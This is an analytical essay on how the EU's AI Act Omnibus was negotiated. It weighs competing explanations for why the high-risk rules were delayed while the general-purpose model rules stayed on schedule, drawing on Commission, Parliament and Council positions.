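| Explanation | July 2025 refusal | November 2025 draft | Watermarking extension | Weaker AI literacy duty | Machinery exemption | Final deal on dates |
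|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the model rules were ready | Neutral | Predicted | Predicted | Neutral | Contrary | Predicted |
| The model duties already applied | Neutral | Predicted | Neutral | Contrary | Neutral | Predicted |
| Costs fell on European companies | Contrary | Predicted | Neutral | Predicted | Predicted | Predicted |
| The code made retreat costly | Neutral | Predicted | Neutral | Neutral | Neutral | Predicted |
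| Europe wanted to bind American companies | Neutral | Predicted | Contrary | Neutral | Neutral | Predicted |
| The Commission protected its AI Office | Neutral | Predicted | Contrary | Neutral | Neutral | Neutral |
| Lawmakers feared the most capable models | Neutral | Predicted | Neutral | Neutral | Neutral | Predicted |
| Developers already had enough relief | Neutral | Predicted | Predicted | Neutral | Neutral | Predicted |

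The columns for the draft and the final deal barely separate the explanations, so counting the "predicted" cells would be misleading. The four columns before and between them are more informative, though some of their cells are debatable.

In July 2025 the Commission refused to pause either set of rules. Because the refusal applied to both, it gives little support to any explanation of why the EU later treated them differently. It also counts against the cost explanation, because the heads of dozens of European companies had asked for a pause the day before.

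The machinery exemption counts against the readiness explanation because all twelve product sectors lacked standards, but only machinery left the high-risk regime. The exemption also created more unfinished work, since the Commission now has to write separate AI requirements for machines. Someone could mark this cell neutral instead, because readiness is meant to explain the delay and not the exemptions, but readiness would still not explain the whole Omnibus.

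The watermarking extension neither supports nor weakens the cost explanation, because it helped European and American companies alike. It also isn't evidence for or against the code explanation, because the Commission expected the labelling code to be ready in time and did not tie the extension to it.

The evidence is stronger against the explanation that the Commission acted out of self-interest. The Commission proposed the six-month extension even for chatbots that its own AI Office was due to supervise, which would be an unlikely first step for an organisation trying to protect its own enforcement work. But the extension was short and did not apply to new systems, so it is weaker evidence than a long suspension would have been.

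### Whether readiness was a cause or a justification

Nobody seriously disputes that the standards for high-risk systems were late. People disagree about whether this caused the EU to delay the rules or gave politicians a respectable reason to do what businesses wanted.

In the working table of 8 May, the wording about late standards and authorities is the same in the Commission's draft, the European Parliament's and Council's mandates, and the agreement. This consistency is weak evidence because Parliament and the Council started from the Commission's text and had no reason to rewrite a convenient justification.

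In December, governments asked the European Commission what would happen if the standards were still missing in December 2027. Officials said the high-risk duties would apply anyway. They said companies could rely on Commission guidelines in the meantime and could comply without the standards, which are voluntary.

By that reasoning, the Commission could also have kept the August 2026 date if it had finished adequate guidelines in time. A sceptic could conclude that the Commission did not try very hard to avoid a delay that many businesses and governments wanted.

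The best evidence in the public record that readiness was a real cause is the draft's movable start date, which allowed the duties to start early. An official using readiness as an excuse for a longer delay would have had little reason to allow that. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the Commission may also have liked having control over the date.

Parliament and the Council then removed that mechanism, so readiness explains the design of the Commission's draft better than it explains the exact length of the delay in the final law.

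Businesses also wanted changes to the rules themselves. In February 2026 DIGITALEUROPE described the need for a delay as "widely acknowledged", but complained that the Commission had bundled it with only modest changes to the rules. Because the standards were late, people who wanted a workable law and people who wanted a weaker one could support the same delay, so the votes for it do not measure how many belonged to each group.

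Internal Commission papers from the summer and autumn of 2025 could help settle whether unfinished standards were a cause of the delay or a justification for it. They would look like a cause if officials had dropped the idea of a delay whenever the standards seemed to be on track, and much more like a justification if officials had prepared a delay that would go ahead even if the standards arrived on time.

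### Whether anyone with power wanted the model rules delayed

The EU may have faced little pressure to delay the model rules, which would weaken several explanations that depend on it having resisted such pressure. Meta asked for a pause, but it had no vote, and no one in Parliament's two lead committees proposed changing the articles that contain the systemic-risk duties.

A Dutch proposal provides similar evidence from the Council. In comments from February 2026, the Netherlands suggested rewriting Article 101, which covers fines for model developers. Meta had wanted to delay this article, but the Dutch text kept the existing fines without a later start date. It also added fines for providers of the AI systems that the AI Office would supervise, up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for banned practices. The Netherlands argued that the legislation itself should define such penalties.

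The Dutch proposal put Article 101 up for discussion in order to add penalties. Any member state that wanted to help model developers could then have suggested a delay, but the Council's mandate contained none. Some governments may still have wanted one, since they can raise sensitive requests in private, and Germany had earlier asked for different criteria for classifying models.

If no one with a vote was pushing for a pause, the EU did not need a strong motive to keep the model rules on schedule. That would weaken the case for explanations such as fear of the most capable models or a wish to bind American companies. It is more useful to ask why so few people wanted a pause. The finished code, the year without fines and the small number of European developers are all plausible reasons, but the public record offers little evidence to distinguish between them.

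### Whether the draft or the negotiations decided the outcome

The final law followed the Commission's draft almost exactly on the model rules. That alone does not prove that the Commission made the decision and the other institutions merely accepted it.

But Parliament and the Council changed much of the rest. They shortened the watermarking extension, kept an AI literacy duty on companies and set fixed dates for the high-risk rules. In February, Agence Europe reported that governments' amendments were moving further from the Commission's version. At that stage, Sweden was the only member state that fully supported the Commission's proposal on using sensitive data to correct bias.

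In a statement for the minutes of the Council of the EU, the Commission welcomed the deal but said it was "deeply concerned" about the deadlines for two of its new tasks. One was to decide by August 2027 where product-safety laws already offer enough protection to justify limiting the AI Act's requirements.

Parliament and the Council were thus willing to overrule the Commission, including on the Commission's own workload. They left its draft unchanged on the model rules because those with enough votes to change that part either accepted it or did not care enough to act.

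It is harder to say what would have happened if the draft had included a pause for model developers. The closest comparison is watermarking, where Parliament tried to halve the extra time the Commission had offered generative AI companies. Parliament would probably have tried to shorten a pause in the model rules too, but the compromise on watermarking suggests that developers might have kept part of it.
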